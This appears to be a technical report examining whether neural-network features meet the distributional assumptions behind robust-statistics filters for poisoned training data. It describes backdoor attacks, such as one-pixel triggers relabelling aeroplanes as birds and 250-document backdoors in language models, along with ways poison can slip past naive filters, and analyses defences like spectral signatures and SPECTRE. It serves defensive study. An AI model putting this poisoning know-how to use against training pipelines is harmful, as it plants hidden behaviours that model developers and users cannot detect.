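# Do deep network features satisfy the distributional assumptions of robust statistics?

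## How robust statistics is used to filter poisoned training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with some of the data that someone else uses to train a model, but doesn't change the model or the training code. Some defences use robust statistics to find the tampered examples. Robust statistics estimates the properties of a population when part of the sample is false. Its methods have mathematical guarantees, each of which assumes something about the distribution of the untampered examples. One can measure whether the features of a trained neural network meet these assumptions.

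### Backdoors planted through training data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of US street signs that recognised ordinary stop signs correctly but classified them as speed limits when they had a certain sticker on them. Ordinary test images do not contain the sticker, so accuracy on them does not reveal the backdoor. The attack needs little access. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes several scenarios, including one where the attacker controls only a third-party dataset, which the victim downloads and can clean before training on it.

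In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) poisoned CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with ten classes of 5,000 training images each. They took images from one class, for instance aeroplanes, stamped a small mark on each (in the simplest version a single grey pixel), labelled them "bird" and added them to the training set. They repeated this with other pairs of classes and other marks. With 250 poisoned images, the trained networks put between 74% and 99.8% of marked test images into the attacker's class. With 500, the lowest figure was 89.8%. Accuracy on unmarked images stayed at about 92–93%, the same as for a network trained on clean data.

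The poison fraction ε is the share of the examples under one label that the attacker added or altered. Tran and colleagues instead divide the number of added images by the number of clean ones, so they report 250 images added to 5,000 clean ones as 5%. As a share of all images labelled "bird", that is 4.8%, and their 10% is 9.1%.

Poisoning threatens language models as well as image classifiers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Pre-training text has no class labels, so filters that work label by label cannot be applied to it directly. However, *GradSentry* (2026) lists several of these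 filters among the defences relevant to fine-tuning, a later, smaller stage of training.

### Why the filters work on features, one class at a time

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector of numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds learned offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. A feature here means the whole vector of activations that a trained network produces for one example at a chosen layer. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), a feature has 4,096 entries.

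A one-pixel trigger changes only three of the 3,072 numbers that make up a CIFAR-10 image, while two unaltered photographs of birds differ in nearly all of them. Tran and colleagues also ran their filter on the raw images and could not detect the poison there. During training, the network can reduce its error by amplifying the trigger, because the trigger perfectly predicts the label "bird". By the later layers, the images containing the trigger have moved away from the rest.

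*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains the drift by the different features that lead the network to the same label. The network classifies a clean bird image as "bird" because of its bird-like attributes, and a poisoned image as "bird" because of its aeroplane-like attributes together with the trigger. The activations therefore differ even though the output is the same.

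Both groups of researchers separate the features by label before looking for outliers. The poisoned images all carry the attacker's chosen label, so within that class a few hundred of them are mixed with thousands of clean images that should resemble one another. If a defender pooled all ten classes, the largest differences would be between classes such as birds and trucks, which training is designed to increase, and these differences would obscure the poisoned images.

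### Estimating a mean when part of the sample is false

The remaining problem is statistical. The defender has a set of points, most of them clean, and wants to describe the clean ones without knowing which they are. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) states the general version. An adversary inspects n points drawn from some distribution and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The statistician must then estimate the original distribution's mean or its covariance, the matrix that gives the variance in every direction. The untouched points are called inliers and the replacements outliers. An attacker who can only add examples is weaker than this adversary, so a method that works against the adversary also works against the attacker.

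The problem is easy in one dimension. A single outlier can move the sample mean arbitrarily far, but the median of Gaussian data moves only by an amount proportional to ε. In many dimensions the obvious remedies fail, and a single counterexample is enough to show this for all of them.

Suppose the clean features are Gaussian in d = 4,096 dimensions, centred at zero, with variance 1 in every direction. The squared distance of a clean point from the centre is a sum of 4,096 terms that average 1, so nearly every clean point lies at a distance close to √4,096 = 64. Now let 5% of the sample be outliers, all located at the point whose coordinates all equal 1, which is also at distance 64 from the centre.

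The outliers shift the sample mean by 0.05 in every coordinate, for a total displacement of 0.05 × 64 = 3.2. Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives a larger error. The outliers have the value 1 in each coordinate, which is only one standard deviation above the centre, and they raise the median by about 0.066. Over 4,096 coordinates, this adds up to a displacement of 4.2. Discarding points that lie too far out also fails, because the outliers are exactly as far out as the other points. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) begins with such a distance cut-off, but only to remove points much farther than √d from the mean.

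Diakonikolas and Kane give the general rule that an adversary can force an error of order ε√d on all these methods, where ε is the poison fraction and d is the dimension, so the error grows with the dimension even when the poison fraction stays fixed. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) ran simulations with ε = 0.1 and between 100 and 400 dimensions, and found that the errors of the sample mean, distance pruning and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the sample) all grew with the dimension.

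The outliers can be detected because they all lie in the same direction. Suppose a fraction ε of the points moves the mean by δ along some direction. Then those points must lie, on average, at least δ/ε out along it, and they add at least ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. In the example, that is 3.2²/0.05, or about 205, in a direction where clean data alone has variance 1. Outliers scattered in random directions would not inflate the variance in this way, but they would also barely move the mean, because their effects would mostly cancel. So any corruption that moves the mean substantially also inflates the variance in some direction. A standard computation finds this direction by taking the top eigenvector of the sample covariance, along which the sample varies most.

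A simple search for near-duplicates would also find a heap that tight. The attacker can avoid this by giving each outlier its own random scatter, like that of a clean point, plus the same shift of 10 units. Each outlier is then typically about 64.8 units from the centre instead of 64 and has no close neighbours, but the variance along the direction of the shift is still almost six times that of clean data. In *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) describe the core difficulty as outliers that can look innocuous one at a time and still bias the sample together.

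The filter of Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues applies the observation in a loop. It computes the covariance of the data and its largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is no larger than clean data would produce, the filter stops and returns the mean. Otherwise it projects every point onto the top eigenvector, removes the points that lie farther along it than the tails of clean data should reach, and starts again. In the simulations, the result was almost as close to the true mean as the average of the clean points alone. But the filter also needs to be told how large the clean variance can be and how quickly the clean tails fall off, and both numbers come from an assumption about the clean distribution.

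Robust mean estimation and poison filtering also have different purposes. A statistician estimating the mean can keep outliers that hardly move it, but a defender is trying to eliminate the backdoor, and a poisoned image that hardly moves the mean may still help teach the network the trigger.

### The spectral signature filter

Tran and colleagues carried the idea over to neural networks. Their filter, in the form most people mean by "spectral signatures", runs as follows.

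1. Train the network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. Pick one label and compute the feature of every example that carries it. Tran and colleagues took the features from a layer near the end of the network.
3. Average these features and subtract the average from each.
4. Stack the centred features as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector, v. This is the unit vector along which the features vary most, the same direction as the top eigenvector of their covariance.
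5. Score each example by ((feature − average) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

The factor of 1.5 allows for some clean examples ranking above poisoned ones. A defender who expects up to 500 poisoned images deletes 750 from each of the ten classes, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. If the attacker did add 500, the filter deletes 7,500 of 50,500 images, and at least 7,000 of those are clean. The loop of Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues stops when the variance looks normal, whereas this filter removes the same number of images from every class, even one with no poison. Tran and colleagues prove that the poisoned examples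 will rank highest if the clean and poisoned averages are far enough apart relative to the spread of each group.

Their measurements also show how far real features are from the round Gaussian cloud of the example. Adding poisoned aeroplanes to the bird class raised the largest singular value of the features from 1,194 to 1,613. The increase is visible, but the clean birds were already spread widely along several directions (their second singular value was 1,116), and the poison has to stand out against that spread.

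The 2018 filter is still used, though it is old by the standards of the field. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) chose it over later variants because it is the version widely used as a reference defence. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) builds it into a defence for federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without sharing their data. Each party runs the filter on its own examples.

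The best-known refinement is SPECTRE, by Hayase and colleagues, which deals with poisoned features that differ from clean ones in a direction where clean features vary little. It first compresses the features to fewer dimensions, because 5,000 examples are too few to estimate a covariance in 4,096 dimensions. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean part with a robust estimator and whitens the data, rescaling it so that the clean part should have equal variance in every direction. This makes it easier to detect a shift that was small compared with the natural variation of the class. The last step replaces the score along v with the quantum entropy (QUE) score of Dong and colleagues, which combines all directions and gives more weight to those with more variance. A parameter α sets how steeply the weights rise. At α = 0 the score is the squared length of the feature, up to a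 constant, and as α grows without limit only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, because in their tests each extreme left many more poisoned images in place on some attacks. The accuracy guarantee they cite for the robust estimator holds for Gaussian clean data.

### Unusual is not the same as poisoned

All of these procedures treat data that is unusual for its class as likely poison, but legitimate data can be unusual too. In their own demonstration, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues added false points to genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans and filtered the result. The filter removed most of the false points, but it also removed data from some real people, especially those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset contained only four people from Turkey, so the filter treated them as outliers.

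A class of images can contain clean outliers, such as birds photographed from an odd angle or a rare species. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that filtering is only as good as the representation it operates on, and Li and colleagues judge that the assumptions behind certified backdoor defences, which come with proofs, usually do not hold in practice. The guarantees of the filters described here require the clean features of a class to have limited variance or light tails. Anyone with a trained network and a set of trusted examples can compute both to check whether that network's features meet the requirement.

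## Stating which assumption a guarantee needs

Without some knowledge of the clean data, no method can distinguish an unusual clean example from a planted outlier. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the first chapter of Diakonikolas and Kane's 2023 textbook, gives a lower bound on the resulting error. If removing a share 2ε of the clean distribution can move its mean by η, an adversary who corrupts a share ε of the data can make the full and reduced distributions produce the same data. No method can then guarantee an error below η/2 in estimating the mean, however many examples it has. If the adversary can only add examples, the same limit holds with about ε in place of 2ε.

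Every guarantee requires a limit on how much a small share of the clean data can contribute to the mean. The guarantees differ in how strict that limit is and in whether the defender must know the covariance of the clean data beforehand.

### From Gaussian features to bounded covariance

The strongest assumption is that the clean features follow a Gaussian distribution N(μ, Σ) with a covariance Σ that the defender knows. The defender can then whiten the features exactly, so theorists work with identity covariance, N(μ, I), where the variance is 1 in every direction. Diakonikolas and Kane show that any method has an error of at least order ε. Filters achieve an error of order ε√log(1/ε), which is nearly as good. These orders omit constant factors, which the theorems rarely specify.

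The sub-Gaussian assumption drops the bell shape and keeps the light tails. For every unit vector v and every t > 0,

Pr[ |v · (X − μ)| ≥ t ] ≤ exp(−t²/2ν),

where ν is a constant. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues proved that their filter still reaches ε√log(1/ε) on such data if the covariance is the identity. No method can do better for this class. The identity covariance tells the filter what variance is normal.

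SPECTRE has to estimate the covariance, so the theorem that Hayase and colleagues quote covers Gaussian data with unknown mean and covariance. Given a corrupted sample of order d²/ε² points, up to logarithmic factors, the estimator returns a mean μ̂ and a covariance Σ̂ such that, with probability at least 9/10,

‖I − Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2)‖_F = O(ε log(1/ε)) and ‖μ̂ − μ‖₂ = O(ε√log(1/ε)).

The matrix in the first expression is the estimated covariance after whitening by the true one, and it would equal the identity matrix I if the estimate were perfect. The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In this theorem ε is a fraction of the whole sample, but in their experiments Hayase and colleagues divide by the number of clean examples.

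The original results are narrower than the quotation. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues prove the covariance bound for Gaussians with mean zero and the mean bound for data with identity covariance. The two results can be combined, but the mean bound then holds in whitened units. The mean bound that Hayase and colleagues print cannot hold for every Σ, because multiplying all features by ten would multiply the left side by ten and leave the right side unchanged.

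The Gaussian shape also matters more for the covariance than for the mean. The filter checks a mean using the variance of linear functions of the features, but it checks a covariance using the variance of quadratic functions, which depends on fourth moments. The covariance determines the fourth moments of a Gaussian but not of other distributions, so clean features with positive excess kurtosis can fail the same test that poisoned features fail.

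A weaker assumption is that the fourth moment E[(v · (X − μ))⁴] is at most a constant for every unit vector v. When the variance is 1, this moment equals the excess kurtosis plus 3, so the assumption bounds the kurtosis in every direction. The textbook's second chapter, *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, gives an error of order ε^(1−1/k) for identity covariance and bounded k-th moments, which is ε^(3/4) for k = 4.

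The weakest assumption in common use is bounded covariance, which requires the variance vᵀΣv to be at most σ² for every unit vector v. It allows any tails compatible with that variance. Under this assumption, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues reach an error of order σ√ε, and no method can do better in general.

| Assumption on the clean data | Error in the mean | The same at ε = 9.1%, constant set to 1 | Sample size, up to logarithms |
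|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, covariance I | ε√log(1/ε) by filtering | 0.14 | d/ε² |
| Sub-Gaussian, covariance I | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.14 | d/ε² |
| Gaussian, covariance unknown | ε√log(1/ε), whitened | 0.14 | d²/ε² |
| Fourth moments bounded, covariance I | ε^(3/4) | 0.17 | d/ε^(3/2) |
| Covariance at most σ²I | σ√ε | 0.30 σ | d/ε |

At the poison fractions used in the CIFAR-10 experiments, assuming light tails rather than just bounded covariance improves the rate by a factor of only about two. At ε = 0.1%, the factor is twelve, so the exact tail assumption matters most against an attacker who needs very little poison. At ε = 9%, a large σ can weaken the guarantee more than a heavy tail does.

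The table omits sub-Gaussian data whose covariance the defender does not know. Until 2024, the best polynomial-time method for this case had error no better than √ε, so it gained nothing from the light tails. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) reduced the error to ε^(1−1/m) for any even m. Its algorithm needs an upper bound on the m-th moment that holds in all directions at once, but computing the largest such moment is believed to be intractable. The algorithm therefore searches for a certificate, which writes the bound minus the moment as a sum of squared polynomials and so shows that the difference cannot be negative. The paper proves that every sub-Gaussian distribution has such a certificate.

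The proof uses moments of all orders. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, for any fixed order, some distributions have Gaussian-like moments up to that order but lack a certificate even for the fourth moment. *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) extends the approach to log-concave distributions, some of which have heavier, exponential tails. It also covers unknown covariance.

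For a defender, these results show what is possible in principle. The required sample size grows polynomially in d^m, and with m = 4 and d = 4,096 dimensions, d^m is about 3 × 10¹⁴. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues also cite evidence that no efficient method can avoid a sample requirement of this kind.

### Stability, the property the proofs use

None of the filter proofs needs the full shape of the clean distribution. What they need is the condition that the textbook calls stability. Take a finite set S of clean points, a fraction ε and a number δ ≥ ε. The set is (ε, δ)-stable with respect to μ if, for every unit vector v and every subset S′ that keeps at least a share 1 − ε of the points,

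1. the average of v · (x − μ) over S′ is at most δ in absolute value, and
2. the average of (v · (x − μ))² over S′ differs from 1 by at most δ²/ε.

In words, deleting any fraction ε of the clean points, however they are chosen, moves the mean by at most δ and keeps the variance in each direction within δ²/ε of 1. The definition assumes whitened data.

The value of δ depends on the tail assumption. Deleting an ε fraction of the points shifts the mean most when those points form one tail along some direction. In a Gaussian, the outermost ε fraction lies about √log(1/ε) standard deviations out, so deleting it moves the mean by about ε√log(1/ε). This is the δ for sub-Gaussian data and also the error rate in the table. With bounded k-th moments, δ is of order ε^(1−1/k).

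If we assume only bounded covariance, a clean sample may not be stable, because a few extreme points can inflate its variance. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia prove in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* that, except with exponentially small probability, some subset containing at least a 1 − ε fraction of the sample is stable, with δ of order √ε. The proofs then count the clean points outside this subset as outliers. A defender who relies on bounded covariance therefore accepts that the filter may delete the rarest clean images.

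The step of the proof that justifies stopping shows why stability is the right condition. Suppose a filter stops with data whose largest variance is 1 + λ. A share 1 − ε of the data is clean and a share ε is outliers, and each group has its own average. Along the line that joins the two averages, the total variance is

(1 − ε) × (clean variance) + ε × (outlier variance) + ε(1 − ε) × (distance between the averages)².

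This total is at most 1 + λ. Stability guarantees that the clean variance is at least 1 − δ²/ε, whichever clean points are missing, and the outlier variance cannot be negative. These facts bound the third term, so the distance between the averages is at most of order δ/ε + √(λ/ε). The outliers are a fraction ε of the data, so they shift the mean by ε times that distance. Together with the effect of the missing clean points, the error is at most of order δ + √(ελ), which is of order δ if the largest variance is about what clean data would give.

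Without stability, removing clean points could lower the clean variance, and outliers could then add that much variance back without raising the total variance. Even if an attacker only adds images, the filter removes some clean ones in every round.

Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, use a weaker condition that concerns only the mean. A set is (r, ε)-resilient around μ if every subset that keeps at least 1 − ε of the points has an average within r of μ. With unlimited computing time, this is enough to estimate the mean by finding any large resilient subset of the corrupted data and taking its average. That subset and the clean set share most of their points, and resilience implies that both averages are close to the average of the shared points.

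They also prove that a distribution is resilient exactly when its tails are thin, meaning that in every direction the outermost ε of the distribution lies on average at most r(1 − ε)/ε from the mean. This condition lets us compare assumptions numerically, without unknown constants. With variance 1 and ε = 9.1%, the top 9.1% of a Gaussian lies on average 1.80 standard deviations from the mean, which gives r = 0.18. The worst possible distribution with the same variance has its entire top 9.1% at 3.16 standard deviations, which gives r = 0.32. So at this poison fraction, if the variance along a direction is fixed, heavy tails make the mean less than twice as fragile as Gaussian tails do.

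A filter that deletes points by a fixed rule needs a further assumption. The textbook's tail-bound filter assumes that, in every direction and for every t > 0, at most a share exp(−t²/2) of the clean points lie more than 2t + 2 from the mean. If more than four times as many points as this bound allows lie beyond some distance, the filter deletes all the points beyond it. Under the assumption, fewer than a third of the deleted points are clean. If the clean points have heavier tails, the proof of this no longer applies.

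A randomised filter needs only stability. It deletes each point with probability proportional to its score, so its guarantee is looser. On average it deletes at least as many outliers as clean points, and with probability at least two thirds it deletes at most a 2ε fraction of the clean data in total.

### Why the size of the constant matters

Pixel values are bounded, and a trained network with finite weights computes a continuous function of them, so its features lie inside a ball of some radius R. Language model features are also bounded, because the models read a limited number of tokens from a finite vocabulary. The projection of the features onto any direction therefore lies in an interval of length 2R, which means it has variance at most R² and is sub-Gaussian with a constant proportional to R². Every trained network's features thus satisfy both "bounded covariance" and "sub-Gaussian".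 They are never exactly Gaussian, since a Gaussian is unbounded, but that alone matters little.

The bounds obtained in this way are too large to help. Steinhardt and colleagues note that simple pruning gives an error of order ερ when the clean set has diameter ρ, and that ρ usually grows with the dimension. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Tran and colleagues, the average bird feature has length 78.8, so a ball around the origin that contains all the features has R² of at least 6,200. The largest variance of the clean bird features in any direction is about 285, less than a twentieth of that. The test should therefore be how large σ or ν is compared with the shift that the poison causes, rather than whether the features are sub-Gaussian.

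There are also two ways to measure the constant, and they can give different results. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues distinguish distributions that are sub-Gaussian on a fixed scale from hypercontractive ones, whose tails are light relative to the variance in the same direction. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 1 for one image in a thousand and 0 for all others. Its output never exceeds 1, so it is sub-Gaussian on a fixed scale. But its standard deviation is only 0.032, so the rare images lie almost 32 standard deviations from the mean, and its excess kurtosis is about 995.

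The spectral signature filter works on the fixed scale, where such a neuron contributes almost nothing. SPECTRE whitens first, and this moves those clean images far from the rest. A filter that whitens therefore needs the hypercontractive version of the assumption. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues show that a distribution is hypercontractive in this sense exactly when its whitened form is sub-Gaussian.

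Software encodes the assumption as specific numerical thresholds. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, describe those in a widely used implementation of the eigenvalue filter. The filter treats data as corrupted if the largest variance exceeds 1 + 3τ log(1/τ), where τ is the share of outliers the user expects. It then chooses which points to delete by comparing the observed tail with that of a standard Gaussian. For τ = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.7. Clean bird features with a variance of 285 would exceed it, so the filter would start deleting clean examples. Whitening would correct the scale, but Anderson and Phillips found that the threshold also needs a term of √(d/n) unless the number of examples n is much larger than the number of dimensions d.

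### How far apart poison and clean data must be

The filter of Tran and colleagues comes with its own guarantee, which assumes bounded covariance and nothing about tails. Let D be the clean distribution and W the distribution of the poisoned features, and let both have variance at most σ² in every direction. Let F be the mixture that contains a share ε of W, and let v be the direction in which F varies most. The lemma states that if

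‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut t separates the two groups. Fewer than ε of the clean features lie farther than t from the pooled average along v, and fewer than ε of the poisoned features lie closer than t.

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which says that at most a fraction 1/k² of any distribution lies k or more standard deviations from its mean. To reduce that fraction to ε, the cut must be 1/√ε standard deviations from the mean, which is 3.3 when ε is 9.1%. For a Gaussian, 1.7 would be enough. The two groups lie on opposite sides of the cut and each needs this margin, so their means must be about 2σ/√ε apart along v, which is a squared distance of about 4σ²/ε.

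The rest of the factor 6 allows for v not pointing exactly from one average to the other. Writing Δ for the difference between the averages, the covariance of the mixture is

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The shift alone gives a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along its own direction, and the variance along v must be at least as large. The spread inside the two groups can contribute at most σ² to the variance along v, so the rest must come from the shift, and v must point largely along Δ. The lemma assumes that ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε. Under that assumption, at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖² lies along v, which gives the 4σ²/ε that Chebyshev's inequality requires.

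Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant, and it is slightly too small. Their filter measures distances from the pooled average, which the poisoned examples have already shifted towards themselves. With that shift included, the argument needs a constant of about 7 at ε = 9.1%. Their finite-sample version uses 10 and assumes many more examples than a CIFAR-10 class contains.

Boundedness alone cannot satisfy this lemma's condition. If the defender knows only that features lie in a ball of radius R, then σ² is R² and the two averages are at most 2R apart. Even at that distance, the condition is 4R² ≥ 6R²/ε, which holds only if the poison fraction ε is at least 150%.

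### Checking the lemma against measured features

Tran and colleagues report enough about two of their attacks, aeroplanes labelled as birds and cars labelled as cats, to test the lemma on real features. Their table lists the largest singular values of the features with and without poison, and how far the poison moved the class average.

A singular value s of the centred feature matrix corresponds to a variance of s²/n, where n is the number of images. For the 5,000 clean bird images, the largest singular value is 1,194, so the largest variance is 1,194²/5,000, or 285. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the poisoned fraction ε is 1/11. The poison moved the average by 6.19, so the clean and poisoned averages are 11 × 6.19 = 68 apart.

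| | Birds | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Largest clean variance in any direction, σ² | 285 | 207 |
| Distance between clean and poisoned averages | 68 | 81 |
| Squared distance | 4,642 | 6,524 |
| Squared distance that the lemma requires | 18,825 | 13,650 |
| Clean share beyond a halfway cut, Chebyshev with σ² | 25% | 13% |
| The same, Gaussian with σ² | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Largest possible clean variance along the shift | 99 | 117 |
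| Clean share beyond a halfway cut, Chebyshev with that variance | 8.5% | 7.2% |

The separation falls short of the lemma's requirement by a factor of four for birds and two for cats, but the filter still worked. In what appears to be the same bird attack, it removed all but 7 of the 500 poisoned images, and retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 89.8% to 1.5%. The 750 images it removed from the class were therefore 493 poisoned and 257 clean. This means 5.1% of the clean images and 1.4% of the poisoned ones fell on the wrong side of the cutoff, both below ε, so the lemma's conclusion held even though its condition was not met.

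One possible explanation is tail weight. A cut halfway between the bird averages is 34 units from each, or two standard deviations if the variance is 285. Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 25% of the clean birds to lie beyond that point, but the lemma's limit is 9.1%. For a Gaussian, the share is 4.4%. On this calculation, the guarantee needs a tail assumption, and a Gaussian one is enough.

But 285 is the variance in the direction where clean birds vary most, and the poison need not be shifted in that direction. The same table bounds the clean birds' variance along the shift. With poison included, the largest variance of the bird class is 1,613²/5,500, or 473. The shift accounts for 384 of that along its own direction, which leaves at most 99 for the clean birds there. The halfway cut is then at least 3.4 standard deviations from the clean average, and Chebyshev's bound falls to 8.5%,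 just under ε. Most of the lemma's shortfall thus comes from using one σ² for every direction. The outcome would depend on the tails only if clean birds varied as much along the shift as in their worst direction, and the measurements show that they don't.

This calculation assumes that v points exactly along the shift. If the poisoned features vary no more than σ² in any direction, the reported variances guarantee only that v lies within about 46 degrees of the shift for birds and 26 degrees for cats. The calculation also places the cut symmetrically around the clean average, but the filter centres on the pooled average, which is 6.2 units closer to the poison. A cut through the halfway point therefore also removes clean birds more than 22 units from their average on the side away from the poison.

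With a variance of 285, correcting for the second point raises the share of clean birds that a Gaussian would leave beyond the cut from 4.4% to 12%. Moving the cut three units farther out brings the share back below 9.1%. With a variance of 99, the correction raises Chebyshev's bound on that share from 8.5% to about 21%, and moving the cut outwards restores the guarantee only if the poisoned images are tightly grouped along the shift. A Gaussian with the same variance would leave 1.5% of the clean birds beyond the corrected cut. Bounded covariance alone is therefore a borderline justification for this filter on these features, whereas light tails would justify it comfortably.

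The table's figures are described as singular values of the matrix of centred features in the paper's text, but as singular values of the covariance matrix in the caption. This report uses the first reading. Under the second, σ² for birds would be 1,194 and the lemma would fail by a factor of 17.

The numbers are more consistent with the text. After poisoning, the second and third values for birds are 1,207 and 1,130, just above the clean first and second values of 1,194 and 1,116, and the values for cats follow the same pattern. Adding poisoned rows to a feature matrix produces one large new value at the top and moves the old ones down a place, almost unchanged. In a covariance matrix, which averages over examples, the clean contribution would have shrunk by an eleventh.

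The table also omits the number of poisoned images. The figure of 500 comes from the caption of a related plot and is consistent with the other numbers. With 250 images, the shift alone would produce a variance of 767 along its direction, which is more than the class's total variance would be (496).

A defender cannot repeat the calculation in this form, because it uses the average of the poisoned images. But the defender knows v and the cut, and with trusted clean examples can count the share that lies beyond the cut along v without assuming anything about the tail.

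## Choosing the features, the examples and the test

Such a count covers one direction in one network. In most published work on feature distributions, researchers instead run a standard test of normality and report whether it rejects. The implications of either result for a filter depend on the test, the layer the features came from and the examples used.

### What the tests measure

The simplest check is a quantile–quantile plot, or QQ plot. To make one, we sort the n values of one feature coordinate, or of the features' projections onto one direction, and plot each value against the one expected at its rank in a standard Gaussian sample. Gaussian data gives a nearly straight line. Heavy tails bend the ends, with the largest values above the line and the smallest below it.

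The Shapiro–Wilk test condenses the straightness of that plot into one number,

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, x̄ is the average and the weights aᵢ come from the expected order of a Gaussian sample. W is at most 1, and in large samples it is close to the squared correlation between the two axes of the QQ plot.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap, over all x, between the share of the sample below x and the share that a Gaussian puts there. In the far tails both shares are close to 0 or 1, so a heavy tail hardly widens the gap. The Anderson–Darling test refines this by giving the tails more weight. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) applies it to each coordinate of its embeddings.

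The Henze–Zirkler test checks all coordinates jointly for normality. It whitens the sample, averages exp(i t · x) over the examples for every vector t, and measures how far these averages are from those of a standard Gaussian. Whitening requires an invertible covariance matrix, and so more examples than dimensions. When the matrix is not invertible, the statistic is defined as four times the number of examples. *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays* (2025) reports a statistic of exactly 4,000 for all four sets of 1,000-dimensional image embeddings it tested, and takes this as clear evidence against normality. But a sample of 1,000 images would give that value whatever its distribution, so the four results probably reflect only a shortage of examples.

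### Gaussian coordinates do not make a Gaussian vector

Most studies test one coordinate at a time. An extreme case of an example in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) shows what this can miss. Every coordinate of the feature has the same magnitude |g|, where g is a single draw from a standard Gaussian, and its own independent random sign. The covariance is the identity and each coordinate is exactly Gaussian, so no test of single coordinates can detect that the feature as a whole is not Gaussian.

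But the vector has length |g|√d, which ranges from almost zero to several times √d, whereas a Gaussian vector's length stays close to √d. Along the diagonal direction, which weights all coordinates equally, the excess kurtosis is 6 − 6/d, or almost 6. If a filter scored examples along that direction, the scores would have far heavier tails than any single coordinate.

Real features show a milder version of this. Ahnouch and Elaachak measured excess kurtosis in 5,000 photographs encoded by CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The average was 0.02 along the network's own coordinates and 0.54 along the principal directions of the covariance, which are the directions the filters use.

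Testing random directions can't replace testing the high-variance directions that a filter selects. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) projects features onto random lines and tests the projections. A Gaussian vector would pass this test on every line, but a non-Gaussian vector may pass too, because a random projection adds up many coordinates and, by the central limit theorem, such sums tend to look Gaussian. Projections onto the directions a filter selects don't have this tendency.

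A joint version of the QQ plot compares the squared lengths of the whitened features with the chi-squared distribution expected for Gaussian data. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) uses it on eight-dimensional features, where it works well. With 4,096 dimensions and the 5,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class, it would barely detect departures from a Gaussian distribution. Whitening a sample of n images by its own covariance forces the average squared length to equal the dimension d, and no squared length can exceed n − 1. The typical whitened image would therefore lie at distance 64 from the centre, and no image could lie farther out than 70.7.

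Two precautions help. A defender can compress the features to far fewer dimensions, estimate the covariance and the direction v on half of the examples, and test the other half. Ahnouch and Elaachak run every test on both the real features and artificial Gaussian data with the same mean, covariance and sample size, so any oddity the procedure creates appears in both results.

### How large a departure matters

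Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested the logits of a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A logit is the score a classifier gives a class before converting its scores to probabilities. The network was Bayesian, with a distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, so each image yielded 500 values for each class's logit. For each digit, they took the correct class's logit values for 1,000 images and drew 5,000 of the resulting 500,000.

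The Shapiro–Wilk test rejected normality for all ten digits, with p below 0.00005 for each. Yet the test statistic W lay between 0.983 and 0.998, close to the value of 1 that indicates a perfect fit. A p-value is the probability that Gaussian data would give a result at least this extreme, and it shrinks as the sample grows, however small the departure from normality. The test also assumes independent values, but the sample contains about five draws from each image. The filters' guarantees depend on the size of the departure, and W is a better guide to that than the p-value.

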